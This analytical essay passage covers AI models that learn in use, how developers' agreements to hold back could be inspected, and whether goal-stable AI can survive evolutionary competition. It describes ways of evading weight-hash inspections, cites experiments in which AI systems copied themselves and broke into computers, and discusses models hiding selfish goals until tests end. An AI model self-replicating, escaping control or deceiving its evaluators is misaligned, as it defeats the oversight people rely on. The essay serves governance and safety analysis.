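Liability would also become harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective steps to prevent its model from discriminating by race. Another company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent uses it in a way that gradually and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent who caused the change may know nothing about training, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns. With a fixed model, investigators could at least rerun the same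 version to see whether the fault was there when the agent bought it.

Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, which could intrude on users' privacy. Patel prefers monthly or quarterly inspections of developers and thinks it would be a mistake to lock in rules built around a test before release. If the law requires only one thorough test per release for a fixed model but constant monitoring for a model that learns, it gives developers a reason to keep releasing fixed models for as long as customers will accept them.

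### Holding back alone

Whether one developer could refuse to let its models learn in use depends on how much learning would add. If a rival's models gained the equivalent of three months of ordinary progress from learning, the developer would be behind by a factor of 1.8 at METR's rate. It could make up some of that gap with lower prices, more reliable behaviour or faster releases. If it also stopped releasing new models, it would be behind by a factor of 10 within a year, and few customers with difficult work would stay.

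The leading developers all sell fixed models, but this is little evidence of their willingness to hold back, because none of them is yet losing sales to a general-purpose rival that learns well from each customer. Mythos is better evidence, because Anthropic kept this very capable model from the public for four months and remained one of the leading developers, though it was using the model itself in the meantime.

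Suppose two developers each earn $10 million a month if neither lets its model learn in use. If only one does, it earns $14 million and the other earns $4 million. If both do, extra testing and lower prices leave each with $8 million. Each developer earns more by letting its model learn, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if neither model learned than if both did. Suppose instead that some customers dislike changes in a model's behaviour, so that a developer would earn only $9 million if it were the only one to switch to learning. If both start with fixed models, neither has a reason to switch, so both can keep their models fixed without an agreement.

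In the version with $14 million, the two could agree to hold back for two years. If one cheated, it would earn $14 million a month until the other found out and responded, and $8 million a month afterwards. Cheating would pay only if it stayed hidden for more than eight months, so quarterly inspections would be enough. But if Patel is right about switching costs, the agreement would be more fragile. If the cheat kept enough of its new customers to earn $12 million a month after its rival responded, cheating would pay even if inspectors caught it within a month.

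### What an agreement would have to check

An inspector can fairly easily check that a file of weights hasn't changed by computing a hash, a short string that in practice changes if even one weight does, and comparing it with last month's. The hash doesn't reveal the weights. The inspector must then confirm that the model serving customers uses that file, for example by sending the same test inputs to that model and to a copy loaded from the file, and comparing their next-word probabilities.

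A developer could pass that check and still change its product. It could add an adapter that only some customers' requests use, or let the model rewrite its own instructions. Both would leave the main weights unchanged. An agreement would have to specify whether such changes count as learning, and inspectors would need access to the whole system that produces an answer.

Releases create a bigger loophole. If the rule only forbids changing a model's weights while it is serving users, a developer can retrain a copy on users' reactions and replace the model every five hours, as Cursor did. To prevent that, an agreement would have to set a minimum time between releases or limit training on users' data. Inspectors would then have to examine training as well, including the training of unreleased models.

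That requires access to information that developers guard closely. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

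A competitor deciding whether to keep its side of an agreement might not accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence. One solution is to base the agreement on questions with clear answers, such as whether a hash has changed or how many days have passed since the last release. These answers are much easier to report without giving away secrets than a judgement about how fast a company's research is going.

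An agreement among developers would also have to account for open-weight models, because anyone with the hardware can download one and keep training it. If the participants are competitors, a promise to withhold a useful feature could also break competition law unless a government approved or required it.

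## Could a system with fixed goals hold its own against systems whose goals change?

A model whose skills don't improve soon loses difficult work to better rivals, but its goals can stay fixed while its skills improve. For instance, a developer could keep a coding assistant's refusal to write malware in every release, even though the weights change each time.

Over decades or centuries, though, goals might not stay fixed while everything around them improves. Competition could eliminate systems whose goals put them at a disadvantage, or learning could change a system's goals without anyone intending it.

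### Why competition might favour selfish systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will determine which AI systems survive. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems will probably meet all three. Firms will give their agents different goals and limits. Developers reuse designs and data, so even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors. And people will make more copies of the agents that work best.

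The next premise is that selfish agents will spread faster. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus any illegal ones it can hide. "Selfish" describes behaviour here, not intent. A male lion that kills another male's cubs doesn't plan to spread its genes, but it does spread them, because the mother is soon ready to mate again.

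Hendrycks's argument also assumes that people will give up control over AI agents, since they could otherwise refuse to copy selfish ones. He predicts that firms will drop checks that have found nothing wrong for months and give agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because firms that hold back will lose to those that don't. Once AI systems design their own successors, a generation could take minutes. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will be selfish even if some developers build altruistic ones, although worldwide coordination could prevent this by limiting the competition.

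The premise about selfishness is the easiest to doubt. Extra options help an agent only if using them is profitable and nobody reacts to the agent's having them. Suppose breaking the law would double an agent's profit on one deal in a hundred, raising its total profit by 1%. If one offence in ten leads to a fine of 20 times the profit on a normal deal, the average offence gains one normal deal's profit but loses two in fines. A calculating agent would then obey the law, and an agent with a strict rule against breaking it would earn just as much. Some customers may even prefer a supplier whose agent cannot cheat them. Hendrycks's premise is strongest where enforcement is weak and customers can't tell the two agents apart.

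### Breeders and ecosystems

Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this test today's AI systems are domesticated, since people design new models such as GPT-5 instead of leaving existing ones to compete and reproduce in the wild.

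Breeders can improve one trait while holding another steady. Dairy farmers, for example, have raised milk yields for generations and kept their cows docile. A developer could similarly select AI systems for better programming while keeping their refusals unchanged. But domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger.

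The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in an April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". According to the abstract, as reprinted by The Living Library, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction in breeder scenarios, while in ecosystem scenarios selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. Tierra is one example of an ecosystem. In it, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved that nobody had designed.

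Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. Breeders chose traits such as coat colour or milk taste, which didn't affect whether people could control the animal, but developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape. A statement from the biologists' institute explains that imperfect control favours systems that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*).

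Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control. That is true, but chess programs can only choose moves, so their record is weak evidence about agents that can write code and send messages.

Boudry has a better answer to the point that thousands of users now modify and copy open-weight models. He argues that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred plants and animals, each with their own aims, and produced variety rather than one selfish type. Müller and colleagues object that even if developers select for docility, platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters, and attackers select for offensive capability. Boudry counts this as breeding by people with bad aims. Whatever we call it, once other people decide which versions spread, the goals a developer tried to fix last only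 as long as those people want them.

In July 2026 the dispute turned to testing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders of complex AI systems can test only outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems broke into computers to copy themselves. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that until recently all breeders worked from outward traits, since they knew nothing about the underlying genes.

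Unlike a dog being bred, an advanced model might know what it is being selected for, and it could hide a selfish goal until the tests were over. Boudry and Friederich respond that such a model would already have to be selfish, so selection wouldn't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair point against an evolutionary argument, but it does little to help the developer, who has a model with the wrong goals either way.

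Both sides want to keep self-replicating agents out of the wild. Boudry still expects some to get loose eventually, by accident or through deliberate release, and predicts a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Well-behaved AI systems would hunt the feral ones, and neither group would win permanently. This would pit systems with fixed goals against systems whose goals evolve, and the hunters would have to keep improving their skills to keep up. Boudry's forecast depends on the feral systems improving slowly enough for defenders to respond.

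It may be hard to tell when breeding has become an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable limits for this change, and propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

### What a test selects for

Even a breeder in full control gets the traits that score well on the test, which may not be the traits the breeder wants. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explored this with a population of simulated models. Each model is a collection of "beliefs", each with one number for its effect on the model's score in an alignment test and another for its real value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. Models with higher scores leave more descendants, while real value has no direct effect on which models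 reproduce.

The outcome depends mostly on $\rho$, the correlation between the two numbers. In the simplest version, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is on average

$$\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

This is 25% if the test is unrelated to real value and about 10% if $\rho=0.8$. Eicher ran each setting 50 times. The deceptive share ended at about 35% with an unrelated test, because selection removed beliefs that scored badly whether or not they were harmful. It ended at zero with a perfect test. Selecting more strongly for high scores made the population settle sooner but barely changed the result.

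In a later version, the beliefs came from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 32% were deceptive at the end. Selection probably accounts for only part of the difference, because the neutral cluster lies near zero on both measures and some of its beliefs would have counted as deceptive from the start.

Eicher then tried several remedies. A test that gradually got better at recognising real value lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' scores fell too. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs slightly lowered the models' real value. Combining both remedies with random mutation lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised real value, while leaving scores about the same. Since Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, it isn't clear whether all three were necessary.

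The percentages can't be applied to actual products. Real models aren't made up of independent beliefs whose fixed values add together, and real developers hear about some harms from customers, whereas Eicher's evaluators see only the test. But the mechanism is more general, because selecting on any imperfect score can change a trait the score doesn't measure. A developer who wants successive models to keep the same goals needs a test that would detect a change in those goals.

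### Different goals, similar methods

A system that keeps its goals may lose little by doing so. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two civilisations that begin to colonise empty space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand. The Locusts seem bound to win, since they devote no resources to happiness.

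Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians can expand as fast as possible, just as the Locusts do, and put off creating happy lives until there is nothing left to claim. The instructions their probes would have to carry for this might take up only a billionth of a probe's memory and slow it by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years.

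Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, and the race ends before this handicap matters, though in an endless universe even this handicap would eventually be decisive. The economist Robin Hanson accepted the reasoning but noted that competing as hard as everybody else and then stopping takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

The same logic works on a smaller scale. A foundation that wants to cure malaria and an heir who wants a yacht can hold the same investments for 30 years. Nobody could tell from their portfolios which one had which goal, and neither has an advantage until they start spending.

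Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, generalized this into the principle that whatever an AI with bad goals could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence useful for many different ends. The name comes from a proof about certain games, in which one player can adopt the other's winning strategy.

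Christiano presented this as an assumption and listed ways it could fail. An AI that serves people may be harder to build than one that serves a simpler goal. People are physically fragile, so a war or a plague would hurt them more than it would hurt software. Persuasion or the passage of time could change what they want. An AI whose only goal is winning could also make threats or take risks that people would not. In the comments, Christiano added that many people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

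Wei Dai, another participant in that discussion, argued that an AI that defers to its users will go along with their mistakes, including a failure to plan ahead, while a rival AI with its own goals doesn't have to. If a user insists on spending all their money this year, an obedient AI can't invest it for the next century. Christiano replied that users could ask for something broader, such as making money that stays under their control. The AI would then be free to plan, but users would have to trust plans they may not understand.

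Strategy-stealing works best for goals about what to do with resources in the end, and much less well for goals about how to behave along the way.

### Keeping a goal intact

Waiting is useful only if the goal survives the wait. Human institutions often fail to keep their goals, partly because their founders die and their successors want other things. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, could perfectly preserve a detailed description of almost any goal. They argue that institutions built on AGI could then pursue that goal for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

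Storage is the easy part. Suppose an institution keeps 11 copies of a file that describes its goal. Once a year it compares them bit by bit and corrects any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during the year, the majority is wrong only if at least six copies fail at the same place, which has a probability of about

$$\binom{11}{6}\left(10^{-6}\right)^6\approx 4.6\times10^{-34}.$$

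With 11 copies, the chance of one uncorrected error in a trillion-bit file over a trillion years is then less than one in a billion. With three copies, the same file would pick up about three errors every year. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so it would not hold if a faulty instruction were sent to all 11 at once.

But a goal written in a file has no effect until some system works out what the goal means, including in situations its writers didn't foresee, and acts on it. Today's neural networks hold goals and skills in the same weights, so updates meant to improve a model's skills can weaken its safeguards, as they did for some of Shao's agents.

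An institution could guard against goal drift by keeping an unchanged copy of an early system and asking it whether its successors still serve the original goal. This frozen system could supervise the learning ones for as long as it understood their plans, but that would become harder as they grew more capable. If the successors had to explain their plans to it, they might also learn which explanations it accepts.

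Error correction does not protect a system from a rival that seizes the computers it runs on. Finnveden and colleagues include foreign intervention and internal rebellion among the threats to stability, along with changes in technology or society that favour new values. To last for millions of years, an institution would need to be strong enough to keep all of these in check. Their argument is therefore mostly about what a dominant power could preserve, and it gives much less reason to think that a small system with strong competitors could do the same.

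### Goals that cost something every year

A system can wait until the competition is over to keep a promise to build happy lives, but it has to follow a rule against lying while it competes, so it loses any contract it could win only by lying.

In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how competition could wear away much of what people care about. If art, jokes and conversation stopped helping anyone compete, agents that gave them up and only worked would gradually displace agents that kept them, and the future could be very productive with nobody left to enjoy it. Bostrom thought the surest protection was a "singleton", a single top-level authority that could restrain the competition. This could be a democratic world government or a dictator.

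In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. Respect for other people rules out some effective ways of gaining power, such as theft and conquest. A decent agent can't copy those strategies from a ruthless one and remain decent, so strategy-stealing doesn't help it. A central authority could forbid such methods to everyone, but its power would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

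Hanson has argued that large systems grow rigid with age. In old software, for example, so many parts depend on one another that every change becomes difficult, and eventually it is easier to start again. If minds and institutions age in the same way, an institution with a fixed goal must either become less competitive or rebuild itself from time to time, and it could lose the goal each time it rebuilds.

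Shelter from competition may not keep goals stable either. In more recent writing, Hanson worries that human values are drifting because the world now has fewer distinct cultures and selection among them is weaker. On this view, a culture's values can worsen for a long time before anything corrects them. A protected system would need to actively preserve its goals, for example through error correction and regular tests.

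### One per cent a year

Suppose two groups of AI systems start out equally large. One accepts a limit on its behaviour and the other doesn't, and each year the unrestrained group grows by 1% relative to the restrained one. After $t$ years it is larger by a factor of

$$1.01^t.$$

After a century that factor is about 2.7, and the restrained group has 27% of the total. Its share falls to 0.7% after 500 years and to about one part in 21,000 after 1,000 years. The group can still be growing while its share falls. If it grows by 2% a year, it is seven times its original size after the first century, but it has less and less influence over what happens.

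A one-time loss has a much smaller effect. A group that starts 1% smaller and then grows at the same rate keeps 49.7% of the total forever. An end to growth also limits the damage. If both groups run out of room to expand after a century, the restrained group's share stays at 27%. Shulman's argument therefore depends heavily on the reachable universe being finite.

A limit on behaviour can also slow growth very little. In the earlier example, breaking the law with no risk of a fine raised profits by 1%. If a law-abiding firm reinvests all its profit and grows by 5% a year, a lawbreaker that starts at the same size grows by 5.05%. After a century, the lawbreaker is only 5% larger.

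A protected niche guarantees the restrained group a minimum share. Suppose the law reserves 10% of all spending on AI, perhaps in courts and hospitals, for systems that have passed an audit of their goals. The audited systems keep at least that 10% however fast others improve, as long as the law stays in force. But the owners of the unrestrained systems will have more and more money to lobby against it.

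A dominant coalition can slow its rivals' growth. Suppose a restrained group starts with 90% of the total, and its rivals grow 1% a year faster. If the group does nothing, its share falls to 77% after a century, and its rivals draw level after about 221 years. If it uses its early advantage to tax away the extra 1% a year, its share stays at 90% for as long as it can collect the tax. Its rivals grow stronger if it waits, so the tax becomes harder to impose.

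Members of the coalition would also need a way to check on one another, because any member could grow faster by secretly dropping the limit while the others kept to it. A hash can confirm that a file of weights hasn't changed, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a system that keeps learning still has the same goals.
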